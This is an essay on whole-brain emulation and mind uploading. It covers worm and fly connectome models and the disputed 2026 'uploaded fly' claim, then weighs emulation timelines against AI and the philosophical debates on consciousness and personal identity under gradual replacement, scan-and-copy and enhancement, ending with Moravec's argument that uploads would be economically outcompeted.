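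Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry in small animals, then applying the results to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but no method for making these predictions exists yet, even for the worm.

Learning is harder to model than activity. The LessWrong memo sorts the behaviour of neurons by timescale. Over milliseconds, a neuron turns its inputs into spikes, and researchers have spent decades testing the equations that describe this. Over a few seconds, a synapse that has just been active temporarily strengthens or weakens. Over minutes to hours, synapses can undergo lasting changes in strength, and over days to weeks, neurons form new synapses and lose old ones. The slower the change, the more molecular machinery it involves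 and the less researchers know about its rules.

Most current simulations leave out the slow changes. Every synapse keeps the strength it started with, so the model can respond to events but can't learn from them. A human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would never form a lasting memory.

Researchers can't watch the update rules operate, because the microscopes that map synapses in this detail need dead tissue and so capture each synapse only once. Researchers can also easily study the wrong period. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and neuroscience, describes a likely mechanism in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). A new taste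 sets off two molecular processes, one that wears off after about three hours and another after about eight. A laboratory that assumed only the last few seconds mattered couldn't make sense of its data from these neurons.

Small errors in the update rules could change a person considerably. Antidepressants alter emotional responses, benzodiazepine sedatives impair memory, and lost sleep disrupts learning, all without obviously rewiring the brain. The memo therefore compares an emulation with slightly wrong rules to someone on long-term medication, who is recognisably the same person but differs in mood, learning and personality. This seems a reasonable guess, but the errors might also push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach.

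One way to find the rules is to grow neurons of known types in a dish, stimulate them, fix them at a chosen moment and examine their molecules. Each experiment captures a single moment, and nobody knows how many experiments would be enough. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion.

### What the animal models have reproduced

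BAAIWorm, from 2024, is one of the most complete worm models. It has 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The virtual worm senses its surroundings and zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. Its developers checked five model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and compared the correlations between neurons across the network with those recorded in real worms. The match was close, but they had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The model's synapses are fixed, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

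The best fly model passed a harder test. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons of the fly connectome with the same simple leaky equation and inferred from each neuron's likely chemistry whether it excited or inhibited others. They fitted only the overall strength of a synapse, setting it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons produced about 80 percent of the maximum firing in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Then they predicted which other neurons would respond to various tastes and touches, which ones a behaviour needed, and which could trigger it alone. Results from experiments on real flies matched 91 percent of 164 predictions.

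The model achieved a remarkable amount using only the brain's wiring, whether each connection excites or inhibits, and one adjustable number. But the tests centred on feeding and antenna cleaning, which neuroscientists had already studied closely. The model also had no hunger, hormones or learning, and its neurons fired only when stimulated.

Another team built a model of the fly's visual system and trained the model to detect motion in film clips. Its simulated cells came to prefer particular directions of motion, much as the real cells do. The model did much worse when the researchers changed the connections or which synapses were excitatory and which inhibitory, which is good evidence that the wiring contributed to the result.

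Mouse models are much less complete. Schons cites a model of 50,000 neurons in one column of the visual cortex. The largest detailed map covers about 120,000 neurons, and modellers have to infer many of the connections statistically. Nobody has built a connectome-based model of a whole mouse brain whose behaviour could be compared with a mouse's.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. Its chief executive announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model and the visual model to an existing simulated fly body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activated some of the model's sensory neurons, and the program read the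 activity of a few of the more than one thousand neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. The program then passed instructions such as "turn" or "groom" to controllers that had already learned to imitate a fly's movements. The visual activity in the video had little effect on what the fly did, and Eon called it somewhat "decorative".

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out that a short script would have produced much the same video by having the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A later connectome of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, suggests that this omission matters. It shows local circuits throughout the body working together to coordinate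 behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

*The digital sphinx* (2026), from Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington, illustrates this criticism. The team connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and used deep reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically even though the connectome came from a worm. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, lifelike walking is weak evidence for a brain model if a trained component can produce it. A better test would be to replace the connectome with random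 connections and see whether the behaviour got worse.

People who want uploading to succeed were among the critics. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reported that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for agreed definitions and tests. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded that the model was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

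### Whether emulation or human-level AI comes first

Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons is three to eight years away. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping the mouse brain alone will take 10 to 15 years. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will combine data from many individuals. Emulating a particular person, including their memories, would take longer.

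The LessWrong memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, well before Schons's schedule would produce a human emulation. The difference in resources makes this plausible. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while brain emulation probably receives tens of millions a year and employs fewer than 500 people. AI systems already do a lot of skilled work, while no one has completely emulated a worm.

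According to the memo, a human emulation would probably take more than another year even with help from superintelligent AI. AI could trace neurons and design experiments very quickly, but it couldn't make the chemistry run at the speed of software. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes at least several weeks. Most of the steps also have to happen in order. Researchers would need a first version of the update rules before they could test them in a mouse emulation, and they would want the mouse emulation to work before they destroyed a human brain. The memo's estimate drops to six months if everything succeeds at the first attempt and someone spends around $10 billion.

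The memo's author made many of these calculations with an AI model's help and calls them rough. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of several, and is more likely too short than too long. For example, checking that an emulation still learns normally after a year could take a year unless the emulation ran faster than a living brain.

Byrnes reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). Nobody can measure and simulate every molecule in a brain, so the makers of an emulation have to decide which details to keep, and he argues that they need to understand what the details are for to do that. But anyone who understood the brain's learning methods that well could write a program that used them, without copying a particular person or reproducing the brain's biological oddities. Someone would probably write such a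 program before anyone emulated a brain, because that is easier.

Byrnes allows that the race between emulation and other brain-like AI could be close. If researchers already had complete human connectomes when they worked out the brain's learning methods, they might produce emulations soon afterwards. With good secrecy and some luck, there might even be a few years with emulations and no other brain-like AI. But he also gives reasons emulation could be delayed, such as a scan that turned out to lack essential data. Writing in 2023, he expected language models to level off before they transformed the world. If they don't, AI could transform the world before emulation arrives, without anyone understanding the brain.

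Hanson takes the opposing view that people can port a brain without understanding it. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, he argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else in the cell. He cites artificial ears and eyes as evidence, but those devices rely on a living brain to cope with a poor signal. In a complete emulation, any learning that made up for errors would itself depend on the simulated update rules.

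The fly model is better evidence for Hanson. Its makers didn't need a theory of how a fly decides to eat, and most of their predictions were still right. Byrnes's best counterexample is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in pulses during breastfeeding. Researchers knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to reach, yet they took decades to model the pulses from the properties of the neurons. The cells turned out to communicate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as inputs. Someone who didn't know about the pulses might never have noticed that the model lacked them.

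Much of the evidence for porting comes from fast signals, while many of Byrnes's examples involve slower chemistry. So porting might work well for a few seconds of brain activity but fail for learning. Hanson also claims only that people will understand the signals of brain cells within a thousand years, which could be true even if Byrnes is right that brain-like AI will come first.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes avoiding the biology. Engineers would film a mouse in great detail, train a neural network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way, and later train a second network to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. This could take far fewer resources than modelling every cell. But the first network, like the computer in Moravec's eyeglasses, would learn only from behaviour, so capturing memories that the behaviour didn't reveal would depend on how well the second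 network could read a scan.

Researchers could use flies to test whether any of these methods can copy an individual. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right. Researchers could record a fly's habits, scan its brain and see whether the emulation turned the same way. Male flies also remember being rejected by a female and court less afterwards. In a harder test, the emulation would have to be rejected itself and then court less, as a living fly does.

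## Whether gradual change keeps the same person

An emulated fly that kept the original's habit of turning left would show that scan-and-copy can capture an individual's traits, but not that the original fly had survived. For people, survival is the main reason to prefer the gradual route. Many who would never let their brain be sliced up still expect that they could survive having it slowly replaced, neuron by neuron.

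That expectation combines two beliefs, that the finished mind would be conscious and that it would be the same person. Turner and Schneider advise treating these separately, because an upload could be conscious without being the same person.

### Whether the finished mind would be conscious

Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that uploads would be conscious. Suppose each artificial part takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as the tissue it replaces, including any chemistry that matters. The patient then behaves normally at every stage and keeps claiming to be conscious. Their experience could vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay the same.

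If consciousness vanished when the surgeon replaced one particular part, the surgeon could repeat the operation with that part divided into ten. Consciousness would then either fade over several pieces or vanish at a single piece, which the surgeon could divide again. If it kept vanishing at a single piece, one neuron, or something even smaller, would eventually make the difference between full consciousness and none. Chalmers thinks this extremely unlikely.

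If experience faded during gradual replacement, someone halfway through might see only in black and white, yet describe the colours of a sunset correctly and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person whose mind was working normally could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that experience would stay throughout, and that consciousness depends on a system's organisation rather than its material. He thinks simulating a conscious system would produce real consciousness, just as simulating a computer produces a real computer, even though simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

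People can be badly wrong about themselves. Some stroke patients, for example, deny that they are paralysed, although their brains are damaged, whereas everything in Chalmers's patient still works. A more serious weakness in the argument against fading is that the patient's belief proves very little. The copied parts include those that produce the belief "I can still see colours", so the patient would hold that belief whether or not it was true. The argument therefore depends on how far people's beliefs about their experience can differ from the experience itself, and nobody knows how to measure that.

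*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which opposes the gradual replacement argument, summarizes it as an induction: replacing one neuron makes no difference to experience, so replacing all of them one at a time makes no difference either. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can deny that replacing one neuron makes no difference. If each neuron contributes a tiny amount of experience through something other than its effects on the rest of the brain, each replacement would remove a little experience without changing what the patient did or said.

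Biological naturalism, the view that only the right kind of living system can be conscious, has recently been gaining ground, according to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026). John Searle's version, which Hauskeller discusses in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012), is that the mind may depend on special causal powers of the organic brain. Hauskeller thinks we could settle the matter only by building an accurate emulation and seeing what happens. But an accurate emulation would claim to be conscious whether or not it was, so it's hard to see what anyone would learn by asking it.

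Other critics worry that a replacement might copy too little of the brain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes opposition to the Neuron Doctrine, the idea that spikes are the only brain activity needed to explain the mind. If the critics are right, a device that matched only a neuron's spikes would be a poor replacement. But the paper points out that their objection may only restrict which algorithms could produce consciousness. Chalmers can accept that restriction because he already requires the replacements to reproduce everything relevant.

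Schneider and Turner describe a "chip test" that Schneider has proposed. Surgeons would replace tissue in areas responsible for consciousness with chips, and researchers would check whether patients reported losing part of their experience. Such a report would be useful evidence that something was wrong with that kind of chip. It wouldn't show that silicon in general was unsuitable, because a chip that changed what the patient said had evidently failed to copy the tissue's function. If the patient reported nothing unusual, a biological naturalist could reply that a good enough chip would produce that report even if some experience had been lost.

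None of this favours gradual replacement over scan-and-copy. If the right organisation is enough for consciousness, both routes can end in a conscious mind, and if consciousness needs living tissue, neither can. Going slowly would let patients stop if they noticed something missing, but a patient whose experience was fading in the way Chalmers describes wouldn't notice.

### Whether it would be the same person

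Showing that an upload has the right organisation isn't enough to show that the original person has survived. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin of him would have his organisation and his kind of experience, but anyone who killed Chalmers would still have killed him, even if the twin lived.

Chalmers gives one argument that scan-and-copy kills and another that it doesn't. In the pessimistic argument, technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and start an emulation. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has a natural claim to Dave's house and friends, apparently because he is Dave and DigiDave isn't. If the scan had destroyed Dave's brain, DigiDave would be exactly the same, and it's hard to see how BioDave's death could turn DigiDave into Dave.

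Susan Schneider makes a similar point in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), using Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he is still in the scanner and still ill, while the android starts a new life with his memories. Schneider concludes that having the right mental pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. If a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, then no one would survive by being scanned and copied.

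An optimist has two main replies. One is that Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, which is BioDave if he is alive and DigiDave if he isn't. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which many people find hard to accept. The other, which Chalmers prefers, is that the scan splits Dave in two. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, an optimist can hold that Dave isn't strictly identical to either successor, but that both preserve what matters about survival.

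Chalmers's optimistic argument begins with a case in which surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, until nothing biological remains after 100 months. It seems wrong to say that Dave dies in any particular month, and if he survives each month, the person left at the end is still Dave. Chalmers then supposes that the surgery takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. If Dave survives at each speed, it's hard to see why he wouldn't survive having his whole brain replaced at once.

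The month-by-month argument is less secure than it looks. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, remarks that a person could probably survive having 1 percent of their brain replaced by a Lego brick, but obviously not 100 percent. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, do the work of neurons, but Weir thinks it begs the question to assume that preserving function preserves the person. Similarly, Hauskeller points out that water cooled one degree at a time stays liquid until it freezes. A self might also last up to some critical point and then disappear.

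These comparisons show that surviving the early steps doesn't guarantee surviving the later ones, but they give no reason to expect a critical point in Dave's case. A patient whose brain was mostly Lego would visibly have stopped thinking, and water visibly freezes, but Dave shows no observable change in any month. Chalmers adds that Dave's consciousness would continue without a break, which he considers very strong grounds for thinking that Dave survives. Weir reports an objection from Joseph Corabi and Schneider that this shows only that somebody is conscious at every moment, since the early experiences could belong to Dave and the later ones to a successor.

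Philosophers disagree about a closely related case, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. According to Chalmers, in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent towards calling it death. Among those who thought a person's identity depends on psychology, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who thought it depends on biology. Chalmers leans towards optimism about scan-and-copy but would hesitate before undergoing it. He would happily choose gradual replacement over staying in an increasingly slow biological body.

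### Ten years, one hour or an instant

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue against the common belief that people would survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy, even if both worked perfectly. To make the comparison fair, they imagine that scan-and-copy produces a physical network of artificial neurons, atom for atom identical to the one gradual replacement would have produced. They then connect the two methods through a third, instant replacement, in which a tiny device beside each neuron learns to do that neuron's job, and a master switch makes all the devices take over at once.

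Wiley and Koene begin by equating scan-and-copy with instant replacement. The obvious difference is distance, since a scanned brain's replacement might be built across the room, but the devices in instant replacement also sit slightly away from the neurons they replace, by what Wiley and Koene put at 10 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) from centre to centre. Over 86 billion neurons, those gaps add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres, though the total is a bit of a gimmick because no single neuron's function moves that far. The better argument is that anyone who thinks distance matters has to either say how far is too far or accept that two identical brains could contain different proportions of the old person and a new one just because they stood in different places.

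Wiley and Koene then equate instant replacement with slow replacement by the same reasoning. If the slow method preserves the person and the instant method doesn't, either replacement becomes fatal at some exact speed or less of the person survives as the speed rises. They see no reason to believe either. Even the slow method would be quick by ordinary standards, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. They conclude that either all three methods preserve the person or none does, and they favour the first view.

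This resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, even though a single grain clearly isn't a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees from the start that a heap differs from a grain, but nobody has established that slow replacement differs from scan-and-copy. That's fair, though someone who accepts the argument about BioDave already has a reason to think the two procedures differ.

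To see where gradual and sudden replacement could differ, suppose surgeons could replace the same 86 billion neurons over ten years, over one hour, or in an instant. All three procedures would end at the same moment, so the patient would have lived through the same ten years in each case. The ten-year procedure would replace about 270 neurons a second, and the one-hour procedure about 24 million.

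The finished brains would be identical, so the difference would have to lie in how they were made. It might lie in whether consciousness is continuous. Even the one-hour procedure would replace only about 0.003 percent of the brain in a tenth of a second, so almost everything involved in one moment's thought would still be there for the next, as in the ten-year procedure. Only the instant procedure would replace everything between one thought and the next. If this kind of continuity is what preserves a person, an hour may be as good as ten years.

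Another candidate is how long the old and new neurons work together, which is the basis of the published reply to Wiley and Koene, Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. A tree that loses its leaves and grows new ones is still the same tree, but if something destroyed all its cells and replaced them at once, most people would call the result a new tree. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. In a slow replacement, the old parts mostly cause the next state, and new parts gradually become old parts by working alongside them, whereas an instant replacement leaves no old parts to do this.

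Weber illustrates the idea with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. Replacing one part per unit of time means that three parts are still new at any moment after the start, so old parts make up 97 percent of the causes of the next state. That share falls to 85 percent at five parts per unit of time and 70 percent at ten.

The same method gives a figure for each of the three brain procedures, but only if we know how long an artificial neuron takes to become an old part. Weber doesn't specify this for a brain, so the table uses two possible times. It shows the lowest share of old parts at any point in each procedure.

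| Time for a new neuron to become an old part | Ten years | One hour | One instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | Almost 100 percent | 99.97 percent | 0 |
| One day | 99.97 percent | 0 | 0 |

Weber suggests that new neurons become old parts by participating actively in the brain's work. That could happen very quickly, or it could require something slower, such as participating in learning. If it takes a second, replacing the neurons over an hour is about as safe as replacing them over ten years. If it takes a day, replacing them over an hour is as bad as replacing them instantly, because the surgeons would finish before any new neuron had become an old part.

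Weber's reply weakens the step that equates slow with instant replacement. Wiley and Koene had challenged their opponents to explain why speed should matter, and Weber identifies something that speed affects and that people already care about in trees and cars. The reply doesn't weaken the other step, which equates instant replacement with scan-and-copy, because Weber also treats those two alike, as procedures that a person probably wouldn't survive.

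The reply won't persuade someone who thinks a person survives as long as the old mind causes the new one to be as it is. Even an instant replacement meets that condition, because the new neurons get their settings by observing the old ones. Weber relies on a stricter view, that a person's mind has to continue in the same hardware, even if all the parts of that hardware eventually change. Weber also accepts that there may be borderline cases, in which a patient neither definitely survives nor definitely dies.

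Other theories of identity give different answers. If a person is their biological brain, gradual replacement kills them too, although nobody could point to the moment when it happened. If a person is a living organism, they might survive gradual replacement as long as the rest of the body stayed alive, but they wouldn't survive Moravec's surgery, which ends with the death of the body. Whether the gradual route preserves someone therefore depends on which theory is right. Preferring it to scan-and-copy is still reasonable, because it's hard to find a theory on which scan-and-copy preserves someone and careful gradual replacement doesn't.

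### When the mind's design changes too

In all these cases, the new parts do exactly what the old ones did, but someone who wants to keep up with machines needs parts that do more. Ray Kurzweil's example of a man called Jack, which Hauskeller recounts, includes both kinds of change. Jack gets cochlear implants, then devices that improve his vision and memory, and eventually electronic circuits in place of his whole brain. Kurzweil thinks he is still Jack, with "the same silly grin". But Jack's later brain doesn't do the same things as his first one, so an argument from preserved function can't show that he survived.

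Schneider warns in Nautilus that "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you." She reasons that everything has some essential properties that it cannot lose without ceasing to exist. If an enhancement removes one of yours, someone cleverer takes your place. Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells savant-level mathematical ability and the meditative states of a Zen master. For someone who thinks that memories and personality make a person who they are, a chip that preserved both could be safe, while one that drastically changed either might be fatal. By the same reasoning, a drug or genetic treatment that drastically changed either might also be fatal, even if it left every neuron in place.

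Schneider doesn't claim to know which properties are essential, so she warns of a risk that customers can't measure. She and Turner want regulators to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity, much as drug companies disclose side effects. They also suggest counselling of the kind that many American hospitals require before genetic testing.

In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) reports that the philosopher Nicholas Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it improves important abilities to a level within or just beyond what is currently possible for humans, and radical if it takes them far beyond that. Agar accepts some moderate enhancement but thinks radical enhancement would be imprudent because it would change what people value. A radically enhanced mathematician might find the proofs she was once proud of dull and hardly bother to remember the years she spent on them. Agar thinks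 her old life would then mean so little to her that her earlier self would effectively have died.

Agar also thinks people should judge the change by the values they have now. The enhanced mathematician would probably be glad she did it, but her approval would count for little because the enhancement produced it. This seems right, but ordinary life can also change people's values a great deal, and few parents think that having children replaced them with a different person. Agar's argument works only if radically enhanced people lose interest in their past much more completely than parents do, which can't be checked because no one has yet been radically enhanced.

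### How small changes add up

Agar's argument seems to apply mainly to sudden jumps, so a natural response is to enhance people slowly. Suppose someone has a yearly upgrade that replaces a random 2 percent of their memories, values and habits with new ones. Each year's version shares 98 percent of its traits with the previous one, which is probably enough for anyone to call it the same person. About half of the original traits remain after 35 years, and about 13 percent after 100 years. After 230 years only about 1 percent remain, so the final version has almost nothing in common with the first, even though each upgrade was small.

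Ordinary memory can produce a chain like this. Wiley and Koene mention the philosopher Thomas Reid's example of a young officer who remembers his boyhood, then grows old and remembers being an officer but not being a boy. If being the same person required direct memory, the old man would be the same person as the officer, and the officer the same person as the boy, but the old man wouldn't be the same person as the boy.

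Psychological-continuity theorists avoid this result by counting indirect links. In Parfit's version, as Weir explains it, a later person is continuous with you if chains of similarity and causal dependence connect their mental states to yours, even if those states have nothing in common with each other. Chalmers applies similar reasoning to a mind that acquires a completely different architecture. If engineers change one component at a time, and each stage has a reasonable degree of psychological continuity with the one before, he thinks it reasonable to hold that the original person survives. Wiley and Koene similarly note that nobody thinks children die when they become adults.

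The appeal to continuity is a good reply to the claim that any long chain of changes must be fatal, but it may count too many changes as survival. Parfit discussed a series of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of one person's memories with another's. A chain of small changes, each leaving you similar to how you were just before, could turn you into a replica of your neighbour, and very few people would say that you had survived as the replica. A continuity theorist can answer that the new memories don't depend on your earlier mental states in the right way, because they come from your neighbour's life. By contrast, a person who learns the piano uses their own ears, fingers and patience, so the skill grows out of the mind they already had.

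That answer makes the source of each change matter as well as its size. It implies that an upload would remain the same person if it slowly worked out better ways of thinking for itself. The case is much weaker for Moravec's upload, which takes on other people's skills and memories and later buys replacement parts for its mind. The distinction isn't sharp, since people also learn from books and from each other, but installing someone else's memories is very different from reading about them.

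Remaining the same person is also different from remaining human. Hauskeller argues that people apply the word "human" according to a vague and changing idea of themselves, so there need not be an exact point at which someone stops being human. He thinks there is a definite answer to whether a particular self still exists. Someone could therefore stop being human and still be the same individual, much as a person can survive a complete change of character. If Hauskeller is right, Moravec's claim that his redesigned upload would no longer be human doesn't settle whether it would still be the person who began the process.

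### Whether this kind of survival is worth having

Weir questions why anyone should want to survive through a chain of small changes, even if it does preserve the person. He builds a dilemma for transhumanists from Parfit's distinction between two views of identity. On the intuitive view, whether some future person is you is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, which seems to require something like a soul. On the revisionary view, your survival consists only in various continuities and can be a matter of degree. Nations survive in this way, and nobody thinks there is a hidden fact about whether England was the same country after 1066.

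According to Weir, transhumanists rely on both views. They appeal to the intuitive view when they promise that you will personally escape death and enjoy a wonderful future, and to the revisionary view when they argue that uploading could get you there because only your mental pattern needs to continue. But Parfit argued that if the revisionary view is true, identity isn't what matters. Suppose one upload of your mind would count as you. If technicians made two, they couldn't both be you, because they would be two different people, and neither would have a better claim than the other. So strictly speaking you would no longer exist. Yet it would be absurd to think that making the second upload was as bad as death.

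Ernest Sosa replies that people can keep their values when they learn what something consists of. For example, someone who loves cubes and discovers that cubes are solids with six square faces should start to value those solids. Weir answers that someone who treasures amethyst because they think it prevents drunkenness may reasonably lose interest on learning that it's only violet quartz. They disagree about whether the revisionary view merely explains what survival is or shows that people were mistaken about it. Weir's comparison fits better if most people believe in something like a soul.

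But Weir's argument also applies to ordinary survival. If the revisionary view is true, only continuities connect you to the person who will wake up in your bed tomorrow, and most people will still care whether that person is in pain. An upgrade that preserved the same continuities would preserve as much of what matters in survival as a night's sleep does, however much that is. The dilemma therefore gives no special reason to refuse a faithful upload.

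People who value the continuities between their earlier and later selves have a reason to refuse drastic redesign. Weir points out that they should prefer enhancements that preserve as much of those continuities as possible. People who believe in souls should also be cautious, because they cannot check whether a soul has stayed with an upgraded mind. On either view, the safest enhancements are the ones that change human nature least, but they are also the least likely to let anyone match a machine.

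Brennan looks for a way to reach radical enhancement without any individual changing radically. Each generation would add a moderate enhancement to those of the last. Doctors would give many of these before birth or in early childhood, before people had settled values to lose. They would compare each new enhancement's effect with both the individual's own baseline and what was normal at the time. Brennan admits that our distant descendants might care as little about us as we care about *Homo erectus*, but no one along the way would have lost their identity.

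This answers Agar's worry about identity by spreading the change over many lives, so it offers little to an adult who wants to keep up with machines now. Brennan considers adults who have fallen far behind an enhanced society and want to catch up all at once. He argues that they should be free to do so, but only after the kind of assessment and consent that some countries require for voluntary euthanasia, because the person who asked for the enhancement might not survive it. Making the same change in small steps over a few decades would be less of a shock, and a continuity theorist might count it as survival. But measured against the adult's baseline, as Brennan recommends, the total change would be just as large.

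## Moravec's argument that uploaded humans would be outcompeted

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec argued that uploaded humans would come under strong economic pressure to change. He pictured a distant future in which intelligent machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Uploaded humans live there alongside programs that began as specialists in chess, mathematics, engineering or business and have become at least as clever as people. Everyone earns a living in a more or less free market and must buy memory space and computing time.

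Moravec told this as a story, but the argument has six steps:

1. A mind has to pay for the memory and computing it uses out of what it produces.
2. An uploaded human needs a simulated body and surroundings, which take up memory and computing.
3. An uploaded human also has to have data translated into scenes that resemble the physical world before it can work with them.
4. AIs need neither the simulation nor the translation, and they can reconfigure themselves for each task.
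5. Uploaded humans therefore have higher costs than AIs for the same work.
6. A mind that can't cover its costs eventually shrinks and disappears, or merges with another.

He concluded that uploaded humans would mostly fare badly unless they made themselves much like AIs. The fifth step follows from the previous three only if human minds have no strengths that offset their disadvantages.

In Moravec's scenario, some minds would convert raw matter into computers, and others would do research, broker deals, run banks, make art or write programs that customers could add to their own minds. No one would bar humans from any of this work. The closest present-day parallel Moravec gave was the corporation, which grows, splits or merges depending on how well it does. Uploads could fail as companies do, by running out of money without anyone attacking them.

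For an upload, shrinking might mean running more slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a mind running at half speed needs about half the computing but just as much memory, because the computer has to store the whole brain. Suppose an upload owes $100 a day, $90 for computing and $10 for memory, and earns $80. If it had $1,000 in savings, the money would last 50 days. At a tenth of the speed, it would owe $19 a day and earn about $8, so its savings would last 91 days, but it would experience only about nine days in that time, compared with 50 at full speed.

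### Why an upload would need a simulated body

Moravec used a chess program as his example of a mind with no body at all. The program has no information about wooden pieces or an opponent's stare, and it doesn't simulate them. It works on a compact mathematical description of the position, and any board shown on the screen is for the human players.

Moravec thought a human mind couldn't live without senses. He cited sensory deprivation tanks, in which a person floats in warm salt water in darkness and silence and, he wrote, begins to hallucinate after twelve hours. He compared the mind to a television tuned to a nonexistent channel. The mind turns up the amplification to find a signal and becomes less and less discriminating in interpreting the noise. An upload with no senses would be in this situation permanently, so to stay sane it would need consistent sensations from a robot body or a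 simulated one.

Experiments support the basic claim, though not the exact timing. In *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014) put 36 people in a dark, silent chamber for 25 minutes each. Half had scored high on a questionnaire about proneness to hallucination, and half had scored low. Compared with ordinary life, scores for perceptual distortions roughly tripled among the high scorers and quadrupled among the low scorers. Daniel and colleagues also describe a theory similar to Moravec's television, in which the brain's expectations impose structure on noisy signals from the senses. *Hypnagogia, psychedelics, and sensory deprivation* reports that a high degree of deprivation typically gives most people dream-like experiences.

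These effects depend partly on the person and the setting. In one earlier experiment, people who had a panic button reported many more disturbances than people who didn't, which suggests that expecting disturbances helps cause them. Short periods in a tank can also be pleasant. In *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, 48 of 50 participants stayed for the full hour, and 24 said they would have liked longer. But everyone in these studies still had a body and knew they would soon get out. Nobody has tested what happens to a human brain that receives no signals for months, so it would be reckless to assume that an emulated brain would be fine.

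The need for some kind of body is plausible, but Moravec's estimate of the storage it would require is much less secure. He estimated that a human brain would fit in less than 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes. He then supposed that simulating a body and its surroundings might take a thousand times more, for a total of about 10^18 bits, or 125 petabytes. He thought an AI of equal intelligence would probably need less storage, since it would have no body to simulate.

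Moravec assumed the factor of a thousand without measuring it, and he applied it to each person separately. He put a city of a million people at 10^24 bits, which is a million times 10^18, so each resident would have a private copy of the surroundings. If they instead shared one simulated city that took 10^18 bits, each person's share would be 10^12 bits, a thousandth of what he allowed for the brain. Each would still need their own body, but the tank experiments don't show that it has to be very detailed, because the people in them had almost nothing to see, hear or feel. A fairly crude body in a fairly crude room would already be a great improvement on that, and simulating both should take far less computing than simulating the brain.

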